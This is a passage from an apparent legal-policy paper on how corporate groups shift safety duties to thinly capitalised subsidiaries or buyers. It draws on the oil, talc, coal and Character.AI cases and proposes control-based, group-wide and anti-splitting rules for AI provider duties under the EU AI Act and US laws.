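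The evidence on reorganising is mixed, but much of the disagreement comes from grouping different kinds of harm together. Companies seem to have moved activities outside the group when the harms were slow and easy to overlook, such as occupational disease and leaking wells. They kept oil tankers within the group, where a spill would make the news the same day and reporters would ask whose oil it was, though they often put the ships in a subsidiary. That arrangement is the closest to the model company in the running example, but no study measures how often parents use it to avoid liability.

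The *Bestfoods* evidence also shows that the public can lose even when a group does not reorganise. The subsidiaries already existed, and their parents cut back on precautions after a court ruling gave them more protection from liability. An AI group that set up a European subsidiary for tax reasons could cut back on precautions in the same way after a favourable judgment.

### From oil and chemicals to AI

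The oil companies shipped more of their own crude partly because they could not make independent carriers careful. A representative of Chevron's shipping business told Brooks that the best way to reduce the risk of spills was for the company to manage transport itself. An AI developer can keep the same control without holding the legal role. In the running example, the parent does the work itself, so it does not have to trust a contractor to be careful. It therefore lacks the strongest reason the large oil companies had to keep shipping in-house, which makes it easier to shed safety obligations.

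Controlling another company from a distance also leaves evidence, which makes it riskier to shed safety obligations this way. Brooks mentions an American case in which a court treated Standard Oil's safety manuals as evidence that it controlled its contractors. A parent company that runs another company's model would have server logs, release approvals and messages between engineers, which are much better evidence of control than a manual.

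Companies can shed obligations faster when their assets are intangible. The factories in the *Bestfoods* research could not move to a region with friendlier courts. The large oil companies took until 1996 to raise their share of the tanker fleet from about 30 to 42 percent. But a corporate group can assign a model's weights to another affiliate by signing a document. It could do so after the first internal warning of a dangerous fault, before any outsider knew of a reason to object.

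But a frontier model is worth little to a buyer without the computers and engineers to run it, which makes a real sale to a weak company harder. Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation depends on small suppliers being able to do the hazardous work themselves. Hardly any small company could train a frontier model, though many could sell access to one or handle customers' complaints.

An older model earns less as newer models attract its customers, but the work of monitoring it and reporting incidents continues. An ageing well is in roughly the same position. A small company could run the old model cheaply, and selling it to one would rid the developer of the remaining duties. No evidence yet shows that AI developers sell old models for this reason, but the well data suggest that such sales deserve more attention than sales of the newest models.

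The comparison with oil wells supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that evasion is easier to spot among a few frontier developers. A state regulator has to track thousands of wells changing hands every year, whereas an AI regulator could read every transfer agreement. But the small number of developers also makes their risk harder for insurers to judge. Texas insurers could look at a driller's own record and those of many similar companies, while an insurer assessing a frontier developer has few comparable companies and no history of catastrophic accidents to learn from.

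A valuable brand discourages shedding if the public notices the harm and connects it with the company. According to the insurer Lloyd's of London, Exxon spent $2 billion protecting its image after the Exxon Valdez spill. AI developers may be more exposed, because customers choose a chatbot by its name, whereas few motorists know which tanker carried their petrol. Removing the parent's name from the product would therefore hurt an AI group more than it hurt Texaco. But a brand does little to prevent harm that is hard to trace, such as a crime in which the model's role never becomes known. Listed companies, which often have well-known names, increased their ground pollution more than other companies did after *Bestfoods*.

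When the possible harm is larger, the parent can save more by shedding its liability, as the economic theory section showed, but a smaller chance of being held responsible is enough to make it careful. The table shows both effects for the same example, in which €3 million of tests cut the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It assumes the parent can pay whatever the model company cannot, if a court orders it to.

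| Harm from the accident | Parent's expected saving if it sheds all liability and skips the tests | Chance of having to pay the rest that makes the tests worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €4.5 million | 34% |
| €5 billion | €12.5 million | 6.6% |
| €20 billion | €42.5 million | 1.6% |

If an accident could cause €20 billion in harm, a parent that sees a 2 percent chance of liability has reason to run the tests. Courts would only have to be unpredictable enough that no lawyer could promise the parent it would escape liability. A statute or a clear precedent that removed the last few percent of risk could therefore do much more damage in AI than *Bestfoods* did in the chemical industry.

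The percentages in the table rest on the assumption that managers take a small chance of an enormous loss seriously. After *Bestfoods*, parents close to financial distress cut back the most, perhaps because they needed money right away and the cleanup bills would come years later. An AI developer short of cash and racing to release its next model might do the same, even if the parent's liability were certain.

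Reduced care would also be harder to notice among AI developers. Chemical plants report their waste every year, so Akey and Appel could see the effect of reduced care within a few years. A developer that skips tests for a rare catastrophe may have no accident for a decade, and its incident reports would look the same as a careful developer's. Regulators would need records of the tests, and of the staff and computing time spent on them, to find out whether a change in legal protection had made developers less careful.

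## Case reports: duties passed to weaker companies, and AI arrangements so far

The best-documented examples of companies moving a duty or a debt to another company come from oil, consumer products and coal. They show that such moves are possible and how regulators and courts respond, but not how common the moves are. Cases mostly reach an inquiry or a courtroom when something has gone wrong, while a small buyer that takes on a clean-up duty and performs it attracts no attention.

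### The Northern Endeavour: selling to a weak buyer

The Northern Endeavour was an oil production vessel moored about 550 km off Darwin, in northern Australia. The energy company Woodside had run it since 1999. By 2015 output had fallen to about 2 percent of its peak, and Woodside planned to stop production in late 2016 and begin dismantling the site. Australian law places the clean-up duty on the titleholder, the company with the registered right to extract the oil.

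Northern Oil & Gas Australia (NOGA) was formed on 13 August 2015, with a single director who had worked in onshore gas. Less than seven weeks later, it agreed to buy the vessel and the oil fields. According to Walker (2020), *Review of the Circumstances that led to the Administration*, a report for the Australian government, NOGA bought the shares of Talisman, which already held a third of the main licence, and Talisman then took over Woodside's two-thirds and the vessel.

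The agency that registers titles could reject a new titleholder that lacked money or skill, but Talisman already held a title. The agency worried about NOGA's finances but saw no legal ground to refuse, so it approved the transfer of Woodside's share in May 2016. NOGA had an ordinary reason for buying Talisman, which carried A$326 million in tax credits that could offset part of the eventual clean-up cost. Woodside could not have transferred its own credits.

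The price is confidential. Gibson's briefing for the Australian Parliament, *Offshore Petroleum (Laminaria and Corallina Decommissioning Cost Recovery Levy) Bill 2021*, cites a report that Woodside paid the buyer US$16.5 million in cash and $5.4 million in services to take the assets. Woodside told Walker that it made no specific payment for the clean-up, but that the price took the clean-up cost into account. Later estimates of that cost ranged from A$250 million to more than A$1 billion.

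Both sides may have acted in good faith. Woodside kept preparing to dismantle the site until the sale was certain. In March 2016 it estimated that about 0.8 million barrels remained worth recovering, while the buyer, NOGA, thought that one new well could produce up to 20,000 barrels a day. NOGA never drilled that well, but it kept the existing ones producing about 3,000 barrels a day, enough to recover all the oil in Woodside's estimate in about nine months. NOGA was therefore right that the fields could still produce oil, but it lacked the money to run an ageing vessel safely.

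NOGA also split the work. Talisman, which NOGA had renamed, held the title, and an unrelated contractor operated the vessel. The contractor had to carry out a safety plan that the regulator had approved, but Talisman controlled the budget. The contractor told Walker that it routinely received much less money than the work required, and NOGA replied that the contractor had "massively overcharged". An AI group could create the same problem by making one company responsible for a model's safety while another controls the servers and the money.

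The safety regulator took formal action three days after the new titleholder took over, because it doubted the company could deal with an oil spill. It issued nine formal notices and directions in just over three years. In July 2019 it halted production, mainly because of corrosion. Oil sales were the group's only income, it had lost money four years in a row, and its main lender had security over the vessel and the licences. The group entered administration, a form of insolvency, in September 2019 and went into liquidation in February 2020.

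This outcome shows a weakness in the power to stop an unsafe activity. The order to stop the Northern Endeavour put no pressure on Woodside, which had already sold it, and cut off the income that NOGA needed for repairs. A ban on an AI model does put pressure on a parent company that still earns money from the model.

The liquidator then gave up the licences and the vessel. According to Gibson, the safety regulator thought the petroleum law no longer covered the vessel because it had no registered titleholder or operator. The government had to take over, and it hired the same contractor to keep the vessel safe. By April 2021, contracts for the site totalled A$231.4 million. The government also gave Woodside an A$8.8 million contract to advise on the clean-up.

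### Who paid, and how Australia changed the law

Australia made the whole offshore industry pay for the clean-up. Since July 2021, producers have paid a levy of A$0.48 for every barrel of oil or its equivalent in gas. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the levy raised A$1.155 billion in its first three years and will end by June 2030. Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell reportedly opposed it, arguing that they had nothing to do with the site, although Shell had been one of the original titleholders.

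The levy protects taxpayers but does little to discourage another such sale. Suppose a producer with 10 percent of the industry's output sells a field to a buyer that later fails, leaving a clean-up bill of A$1 billion. The producer's share of the levy is A$100 million, so it still saves A$900 million at its competitors' expense. Some companies are trying to recover their costs from those involved in the sale. In May 2026 Shell sued Woodside and Paladin, Talisman's former parent, for $83 million (Business News' *Shell sues Woodside, Paladin Resources for $83m Northern Endeavour clean-up* (2026)).

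Parliament also closed the gap that had let NOGA avoid scrutiny by buying the titleholder's shares. Under the 2021 amendments, a change of control occurs when somebody begins or ceases to control 20 percent of a titleholder, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The titles agency must then check that the titleholder will still have enough money and technical skill. The EU AI Act has no similar check when a group sells the company that holds the provider role.

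The amendments also expanded trailing liability, which lets the authorities order earlier titleholders to clean up a site. According to guidance from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the authorities can also give orders to companies in the same group, and to others who profited significantly from the site, could influence compliance or acted jointly with the titleholder. The power is a last resort and covers anyone who held a title on or after 1 January 2021. Different rules apply to those who left earlier, as Woodside did.

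NOGA's parent did not enter administration with its subsidiaries. In August 2026, the Federal Court of Australia let it take over a compensation claim that one of them had brought against the Australian government over licence areas reduced after a border treaty with Timor-Leste (*Timor Sea Oil & Gas Australia Pty Ltd (in liq) v Commonwealth*, 2026). The ruling provides for creditors to share in any money recovered, and the judge found no good reason to suspect bad faith. Even so, a parent that did not have to pay for the clean-up may profit from a right attached to the same oil fields.

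### LTL Management: putting old claims into a new company

Johnson & Johnson (J&J), the American healthcare company, faced tens of thousands of lawsuits from people who blamed its talc-based baby powder for their cancer. In 2021 it used a Texas procedure called a divisional merger, which splits a company and lets it choose which part receives which debts. This left a company called LTL Management with the talc claims and some funding agreements but no operating business (Scott, Gavant and Gross, 2023, *Third Circuit Dismisses LTL Mass Tort Bankruptcy*).

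LTL filed for bankruptcy in October 2021. Bankruptcy pauses lawsuits against the company that files and allows one plan to settle all the claims. J&J's approach resembles naming a subsidiary as provider, but J&J moved existing claims, whereas an AI group could create the subsidiary before anyone had been harmed.

LTL also had ample money, because J&J had committed the full value of its consumer business, $61.5 billion, to paying talc claims. Temple Law School's *The Third Circuit's New One-Step* explains this commitment as a way to avoid the accusation that the division was a disguised fraudulent transfer. In January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the bankruptcy case dismissed because, with this funding, LTL was not in financial distress and so had not filed in good faith. The court likened the funding agreement to "an ATM disguised as a contract" (Reorg (2023)).

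J&J tried a second bankruptcy with a smaller funding commitment, which the Third Circuit (2024) put at about $30 billion. LTL's chief legal officer had admitted agreeing to the cut to resolve the concerns that ended the first case. The court rejected this bankruptcy too, again because LTL was not in financial distress.

For its third attempt, J&J used a different subsidiary, Red River Talc, and a bankruptcy court in Texas. In March 2025 the judge rejected a plan worth about $9 billion. Law360's *Red River Talc LLC and Official Committee of Talc Claimants* attributes the decision to problems with the claimants' vote and with terms that would have released third parties from claims. J&J did not appeal. It went back to fighting the lawsuits and said it would reverse about $7 billion it had set aside for the settlement (Johnson & Johnson (2025)).

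Juries have held J&J liable even after it created LTL. In December 2025 a Baltimore jury awarded one woman about $1.56 billion against J&J, two of its units and Kenvue, J&J's former consumer business. According to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Talc Jury Awards $1.56 Billion to Asbestos Cancer Victim* (2025), J&J officials said J&J would have to cover the entire verdict because it had promised to pay Kenvue's baby-powder liabilities. Other juries have sided with J&J, including one in Los Angeles in June 2026.

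J&J says it wanted to settle all the claims at once. LTL argued that bankruptcy would pay more money to more claimants than individual lawsuits could. A later settlement proposal gives this argument some support. In July 2026 J&J announced a proposed settlement of the remaining claims, on condition that at least 95 percent of claimants take part (Johnson & Johnson (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported a value of $5.5 billion, well below the amount offered in the rejected bankruptcy plan. But the proposal followed a setback for the claimants, whose expert witnesses could not link the powder directly to their cancers, so the lower figure may reflect weaker claims more than the loss of the bankruptcy plan.

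The LTL rulings would do little to stop an AI group from using a poor subsidiary. A subsidiary with €50 million in assets and €1 billion in claims against it would clearly pass the financial-distress test that LTL failed. The group would also lack J&J's reason to fund its subsidiary generously, because fraudulent-transfer law hardly applies to a company that never had valuable assets.

### Coal contractors and blocked permits

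American coal companies could pass responsibility for restoring mined land to contract operators. A 1977 federal law placed that responsibility on the permit holder. The company that owned the coal had a small contractor obtain the mining permit, dig the coal and deliver it. If the contractor ran out of money, the land might stay unrestored while the coal company hired another contractor. Coal companies also had ordinary business reasons to use contractors, since a small firm might mine a thin seam more cheaply than a large one.

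Some early decisions depended heavily on who held the permit. In a 1988 case summarised by OSMRE, the federal office that regulates surface mining, Clark Coal held the permit and was responsible for the violations, although another company removed the coal. In a 1985 case, a company owned the mine site and 60 percent of the contractor's shares, gave the contractor technical help and bought its coal. The judge still held only the contractor responsible, which held the permit and had its own equipment, payroll and insurance.

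The 1977 law also let regulators act against the company behind the contractor by refusing a new mining permit to an applicant that owned or controlled an operation with uncorrected violations. According to a legal opinion from the U.S. Department of the Interior, Congress meant to deny new permits to those who had "evaded direct enforcement" or let operations under their control leave violations uncorrected. The regulator could withhold a coal company's next permit until somebody repaired the damage, without having to make the company pay the contractor's debts.

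This made the meaning of "control" important. In 1985 officials proposed a definition, quoted in OSMRE's later rule, that covered any relationship giving one person authority to decide how another mined, handled or sold coal, even without owning shares. It also dealt with owners whose coal somebody else mined under a contract. The final rule, adopted in 1988, blocked permits because of violations by the applicant or by anyone who owned or controlled the applicant.

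The mining industry challenged the rule, and in 1997 a federal appeals court struck it down. Under the statute, only violations at operations "owned or controlled by the applicant" could justify refusing a permit (Federal Register (2000), the official notice of the replacement rule). In 1999 the same court upheld permit blocks based on violations at operations further down the applicant's chain of control, even if the applicant did not own those operations directly (Environmental Law Reporter's *National Mining Ass'n v. Department of the Interior* (1999)).

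In a hypothetical example, a coal company controls contractor A, which abandons a damaged hillside. If the coal company applies for a permit, the regulator can refuse because the applicant controls the operation at fault. If the company instead sets up contractor B to apply, under the 1997 reading the regulator cannot refuse B a permit over A's violation, because B never controlled A or the hillside. This is so even though the coal company controls A and set up B.

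An AI rule with the same wording would have the same gap, since a group could release its next model through a new subsidiary. Blocking permits also works only where a company needs permission to operate and wants to keep operating. California and New York do not require a permit to train or release a frontier model, and the EU does not require one for a general-purpose model.

### Character.AI and Google

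The AI case closest to these examples concerns Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets users talk to artificial characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using the app heavily. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on language models at Google and left in November 2021 to start the company. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model and hired both founders and several key employees. Shazeer became a vice-president at Google DeepMind and co-leader of its Gemini models (Futurism). Character Technologies kept the app. Google has said it holds no ownership stake in the company.

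Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, because of its own safety and fairness policies, and that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google. She also alleged that the founders had set up a separate company to bypass Google's safety rules and protect its brand. In her account, the 2024 deal then left "a shell of a company". Google replied that the two businesses were "entirely separate" and that it "did not create, design, or manage" any part of the app (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

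In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) to continue. Her order accepted two ways in which Google might be liable. One was as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. Her allegation that the app used technology similar to Google's public research would not have been enough on its own.

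The other route was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of LaMDA. The judge found it plausible that Google therefore knew the app was defective. She also distinguished Google's computing services from those available to the public, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

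Neither route required Garcia to pierce the corporate veil or show that Google owned shares in Character Technologies. Both would therefore be useful against a developer that sells its model to a weak buyer but keeps supplying the technology or the servers. Garcia used a veil-piercing argument only to bring the founders before a Florida court. The judge left open whether they could be sued there and gave her time to gather evidence.

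The ruling is weak evidence of what Google did, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the claimant's allegations are true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problems identified in 2021, which could have undermined the finding on knowledge. No court tested this, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. The case shows that a claim against a larger company that supplies the technology can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that the claimant would have won.

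Each step also has an ordinary explanation. Engineers often leave large companies that will not release their work, and cloud providers often invest in start-ups that buy computing power. A larger company that licenses a smaller one's technology and hires its staff gets what it wants without taking on the rest of the business. Commentators have also suggested that such deals help large companies avoid merger review, but merger review is not an AI safety duty.

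The deal shows how a role-based law can leave a duty with a company that has become less able to perform it. If the AI Act had applied to the app, Character Technologies would have remained its provider after the founders and other key staff moved to Google. Google's licence would not have made Google the provider, because Google did not sell the app. The effect would have been similar to that of selling a model to a weak buyer, though no model or legal role was transferred.

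### Grok's changing owners

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, which it first offered in November 2023 to paying users of the social network X. Musk controlled both companies, but they were legally separate. In March 2025 they came under a new parent, X.AI Holdings, which the Commission later fined over X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the combined business in February 2026.

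For European users, the company offering Grok depends on how they reach it. X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, runs the social network X in the EU, including its built-in version of Grok. xAI offers Grok through its own website and app. In April 2025 Ireland's data-protection regulator opened an inquiry into the Dublin company over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The Dublin company controlled the posts, although xAI developed the model.

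The mergers changed Grok's owners but, like any sale of shares, did not by themselves change its provider under the AI Act. xAI is the strongest candidate for provider of the model because it develops Grok and markets it under its own name. The Dublin company may be the provider of an AI system that contains Grok.

Musk presented the 2025 merger as a way to combine data, computing power and distribution, and the 2026 acquisition as a step towards data centres in space. Both are plausible business reasons. The acquisition also added SpaceX's large income from launches and satellite internet to the group, which is the opposite of thin capitalisation. But victims of an accident involving Grok could not automatically collect from SpaceX, because limited liability still separates it from xAI.

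### The companies that sign for Europe

Several other American developers use Irish subsidiaries to deal with European customers. In February 2024 OpenAI made OpenAI Ireland Limited the contracting company for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Google has used Google Ireland Limited for its consumer services there since 2019. Anthropic's commercial terms name Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the contracting company for customers in the same area. Mistral AI, based in Paris, contracts through its French company.

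These contracts show who sells the service but don't establish who the provider is. An Irish subsidiary could be the provider, or it could only sell the service for an American parent that remains the provider. Customer terms rarely need to settle this, because customers mainly want to know whom to sue and which country's law applies.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers only slightly more help. It is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI all signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's public list of signatories uses familiar business names, which do not show whether a parent or its subsidiary signed. In any case, signing would not override the Act's definition of provider.

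The Irish subsidiaries also have an ordinary explanation. Under EU data-protection law, a company with its main European establishment in Ireland can deal mostly with the Irish regulator instead of one in each country. Ireland also offers low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce. The dates support this explanation, particularly for Google, whose arrangement is older than the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act. OpenAI's change came after the EU agreed on the Act but six months before it entered into force, so timing alone cannot rule out a second motive.

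### No known case of avoiding an AI safety duty

No AI developer is publicly known to have restructured to avoid an AI safety duty. Garcia's allegation about the founding of Character Technologies comes closest, but it concerned Google's internal safety policies, and neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 existed when the company was founded in 2021. The Grok mergers and the Irish subsidiaries show how easily a developer can change its owners or its contracting company, but not that any developer did so to escape a duty.

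This is rather weak evidence that developers will not try it. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so they had little reason to avoid its fines before then. The Northern Endeavour's buyer failed four years after agreeing to the purchase, and a model company could last much longer without a serious accident. The documents most likely to reveal a developer's motive, such as board minutes and tax advice, usually become public only through a lawsuit or an official inquiry, and Garcia's case ended before trial.

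## Rules that tie the duty to the party in control

Legislators can still close the gaps before AI groups organize themselves to exploit them. The most direct change would be to impose the provider's duties on whoever controls a model, as well as on the company whose name is on the product. EU data-protection law already uses control as a test. An AI statute could also borrow the anti-evasion wording in the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates the largest online platforms.

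### How data-protection law finds the controller

Under EU data-protection law, a company can be a controller "alone or jointly with others", a phrase that the AI Act's definition of provider lacks. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data-protection regulators, says in its guidelines that the concept of controller is meant to "allocate responsibilities according to the actual roles of the parties". A contract that names somebody else as controller therefore does not settle who the controller is. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* lists two questions: why is the processing taking place, and who decided that it should? In the running example, the training run takes place because the parent decided that it should, even if its subsidiary signed an order for the model before training began.

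In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this approach to Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics. The company argued that Facebook alone was responsible, but the Court held that the company shared responsibility because it had helped choose which visitors the statistics covered. According to the Court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the German regulator could act against both the company and Facebook's local subsidiary.

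IPPT's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible*, an online case note, adds that the Court regarded both Facebook's American parent and its Irish subsidiary as controllers because they mainly decided how to use the data. Two companies in one group can therefore hold the same role, and an AI regulator would want to show that the parent and its model company do. But nobody in the case disputed that both Facebook companies were controllers, so the Court did not have to rule on a parent's claim that it was not one.

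A year later the Court of Justice of the European Union limited the idea. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook Ireland. The law firm Elvinger Hoss explains that the shop was a joint controller of that transfer because it had made the transfer possible. It was not a controller of what Facebook did with the data afterwards, which the Court thought the shop could not have determined. *Newsflash*, a note on the case by the law firm Hempsons, adds that a company can be a controller without access to the data. Under a similar test, an AI developer's parent company could not escape its obligations by storing the model's weights with an affiliate.

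This approach made a small education company responsible for data collection that Facebook had designed, and an AI law based on it would sometimes make small customers responsible too. That is tolerable if the powerful company also remains responsible and each company answers only for what it can decide.

### A test of control

A clause for an AI statute could read:

> A person controls a model if, alone or with others, it has the practical power to train, change, release or withdraw the model, choose its safety settings, decide who may hold its weights, or direct someone else to do any of these things. A person that controls a model owes the provider's duties as far as its powers allow it to perform them, regardless of any contract, company name or trademark.

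Different duties depend on different powers. Only someone who can change the training can remove a dangerous ability from the model, and protecting the weights from theft requires control over where they go. Whoever sets the release date determines whether testing is finished before release. Filtering and monitoring for misuse depend on control of the safety settings, and a company that discovers a serious fault may need the power to withdraw the model. In the running example, the parent has all these powers and the model company has none.

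The clause counts a power whether or not the company uses it. A parent therefore could not reduce its exposure by leaving safety to its subsidiary, although it can under the American *Bestfoods* judgment.

Most of the evidence about who decides will be in the group's own files, so regulators also need a presumption. The statute could presume that a company has these powers if it owns the company that formally holds them, runs the model under an exclusive licence or has an option to buy the model back. The company could rebut the presumption by proving that someone else actually makes the decisions. Unlike the presumption in EU competition law, this one would also cover a seller that owns no shares in the buyer.

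Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that AI duties should follow four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the running example, all four place the duties on the parent, which runs the model, knows it best, earns the most from it and employs the engineers. In other cases the principles can point to different parties. For example, a passive investor may profit most from a model but be unable to change its settings. Control is a better basis than benefit for a duty to act, because nobody can test or repair a model without some power over it.

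### Counting the group as one company

The control test decides who owes the duties, but a group could still use small companies to stay under a threshold or lower a fine. The European Union avoided this in the Digital Markets Act by placing the duties on an "undertaking" and defining that word to include every company linked by direct or indirect control. Control there means the *possibility* of exercising decisive influence, so the European Commission need not prove that a parent gave any instructions. An AI statute could say:

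For every threshold and fine, the law combines a company's training compute, research spending and turnover with those of any company that it controls, that controls it or that shares its controller. Each company in the group that controls the model is liable for the whole fine.

The last sentence makes the parent pay but protects, for instance, a sister company that sells insurance and has no power over the model. Unlike the clause in California's vetoed SB 1047, it does not require proof that the group set out to avoid liability.

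Fines would be much larger than under the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent if a company repeats a breach within eight years. Ten percent would be €4 billion for the parent but only €2 million for the model company on its own. The Commission can also charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a company disobeys an order, which is about €5.5 million a day for the parent and €2,700 for the model company.

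Group counting would also close the gap in California's SB 53 that may let two affiliates train one model while each stays below the computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that nobody has settled whether such thresholds should include the computing used to generate artificial training data. A group could have one affiliate generate the data and another train on it. If the law counts that computing at all, it should do so no matter which affiliate did it.

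Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal, to regulate companies by their research spending, has a similar gap. Its illustrative wording applies the $1 billion threshold to "an individual or entity", so on a literal reading, three affiliates that each spent $400 million would not be covered. Elsewhere they mention "closely related groups of entities", so extending the definition to such groups would suit their purpose.

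They suggest that a covered developer should report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying. If the whole group is the covered developer, it gains nothing by assigning one model to a new subsidiary. However, a small company that bought a finished model and did no research would fall far below the $1 billion threshold and have no duties. A spending threshold can therefore identify the groups that need close supervision, but the law also needs the control test so that safety duties still apply to a model after it leaves such a group.

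The same drafting problem could soon arise in the United States. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier AI developers. If a corporate group could enrol only a subsidiary as a member, the rules might never apply to the parent company.

### A ban on splitting

Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids platform companies from splitting their services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to stay below the Act's thresholds. If a company does so, the Commission can still regulate it as though the services were together. A later paragraph forbids any behaviour that "undermines effective compliance" with the Act's main duties.

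The ban on splitting depends on the company's purpose, whereas the later paragraph depends on the effect of what it does. Proving a purpose would be as difficult here as under SB 1047. The ban also covers only numerical thresholds, while the AI Act's duties depend largely on a company's role. An AI version should therefore cover roles as well and rely mainly on effects:

> If an arrangement leaves a duty with a company that cannot perform it, or avoids a threshold that the group as a whole would meet, it does not change who owes the duty. The regulator does not have to prove why the group made the arrangement. A group that makes an arrangement to escape a duty also commits a separate breach.

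Under this wording, a group that separated its training company from its sales company for tax reasons could keep the structure and the tax saving, but it would lose the exemption from safety duties. The regulator would have to prove the group's purpose only if it wanted to punish the group for the arrangement itself.

Article 13 also lets the Commission demand any information it needs when it suspects splitting, and order specific measures against a company that undermines its duties. An AI regulator with similar powers could require the parent's engineers to run the missing tests, which would often protect the public better than a fine.

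Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, compare fighting circumvention to the fairground game, where a new mole appears whenever the player hits one. A general ban suits that problem better than a list of forbidden structures, because lawyers can design around a list. But honest companies can't be sure in advance what a general ban covers.

### Handing a model to a new company

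Under the AI Act, a parent company can sell its shares in the provider without anyone checking the buyer. The Digital Markets Act only partly addresses this. It requires the largest platforms to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital businesses, including deals too small for merger review, but not to get its approval.

The way a platform loses its status is more useful. It keeps all its duties until the Commission changes or repeals the decision that imposed them, even during a review. An AI statute could apply the same principle to transfers:

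> A person that controls a model keeps its duties after a sale, a licence or a change of company ownership until the regulator confirms that the new holder has the access, skill and money to perform them. After confirmation, the old holder remains responsible for any power it keeps over the model.

Access means having the weights, the training records and enough computing power to correct the model. The regulator could judge skill by asking whether the new holder could repeat the main safety tests without the seller's engineers. A buyer that had €5 million in assets and immediately licensed the model back to the seller would fail every criterion. Another large developer would probably meet them all within weeks.

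The seller stays bound in the meantime, so the seller, not the public, bears the burden of any delay and has good reason to send the regulator complete documents. Australia's trailing liability, by contrast, makes earlier owners liable again after a buyer has failed.

### Downstream companies that add new risks

A downstream company can make a safe model dangerous, and it should be responsible for that even if the original developer remains bound. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses roughly a third as much computing as training the original model did. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, because even a little extra training on bad data can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

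They would keep the threshold and add a second test, called consequence scanning, in which the modifier assesses who the change could harm and how badly. A company that meets either test becomes the provider. They compare two companies that connect a model to a collection of documents without retraining it. Connecting an ordinary company archive adds little risk, but connecting the files of a nuclear oversight agency might add a great deal, even though it takes negligible computing. In another example, a company trains an advanced model on hate speech. The original developer did nothing wrong, so unless the modifier counts as a provider, nobody has to assess the new danger.

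If the provider role moved from one company to the next, the test would turn many more small companies into providers and give developers new opportunities to pass on their duties. Hacker and Holweg write that companies "will – and should" arrange their contracts to avoid the role. Under the control rule, however, the new provider joins the original one, so the hybrid test adds a responsible company without releasing the original.

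The same condition matters for a proposal by the AI Office that Hacker and Holweg support. Under it, a modifier would also become a provider if its work took a model's total computing past 10^25 operations for the first time. Suppose one company trains a model with 8.5 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The second company has used less than a quarter of the original amount, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so it would become the provider. This would prevent companies from dividing the work to stay under the threshold. It would also put the duties on whichever company came last, and a corporate group could arrange for that to be its poorest member.

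In consequence scanning, the modifier does the scan and has an incentive to find nothing. As a partial remedy, Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. They would let developers deposit a reference copy in a voluntary repository, and a new law could presume that a developer who had not deposited one was at fault. For small modifications, they would require only an internal analysis and some documentation, which seems proportionate for a company with twelve employees.

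A recruitment agency that turns an AI office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants should be responsible for that use and for whether a person checks the rankings, because it decides both. The developer should still test the model and explain its known weaknesses, because the agency can't see inside it. If the developer forbids using the model for recruitment and enforces the ban, it should owe no duties specific to recruitment. But the ban should not relieve it of those duties if its own records show thousands of customers ranking applicants and it keeps selling to them.

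### Sharing duties and limiting contracts

When several companies control a model, each may assume that another has tested it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the Brussels research centre CERRE, proposes giving one company the main responsibility before release, so that companies don't duplicate compliance work. Once a product is in use and unforeseen harms appear, the paper argues that rigid roles encourage companies to blame one another. Every company in the chain should then have to share the information the others need to resolve an incident.

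They identify a gap that such a duty would fill. The AI Act does not require the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on the model. But their broader recommendation, that the law should rely on general principles and not fully prescribe roles, would make evasion easier if legislators applied it to the duty itself. A regulator needs at least one company that cannot deny being responsible. A clause could combine the two ideas:

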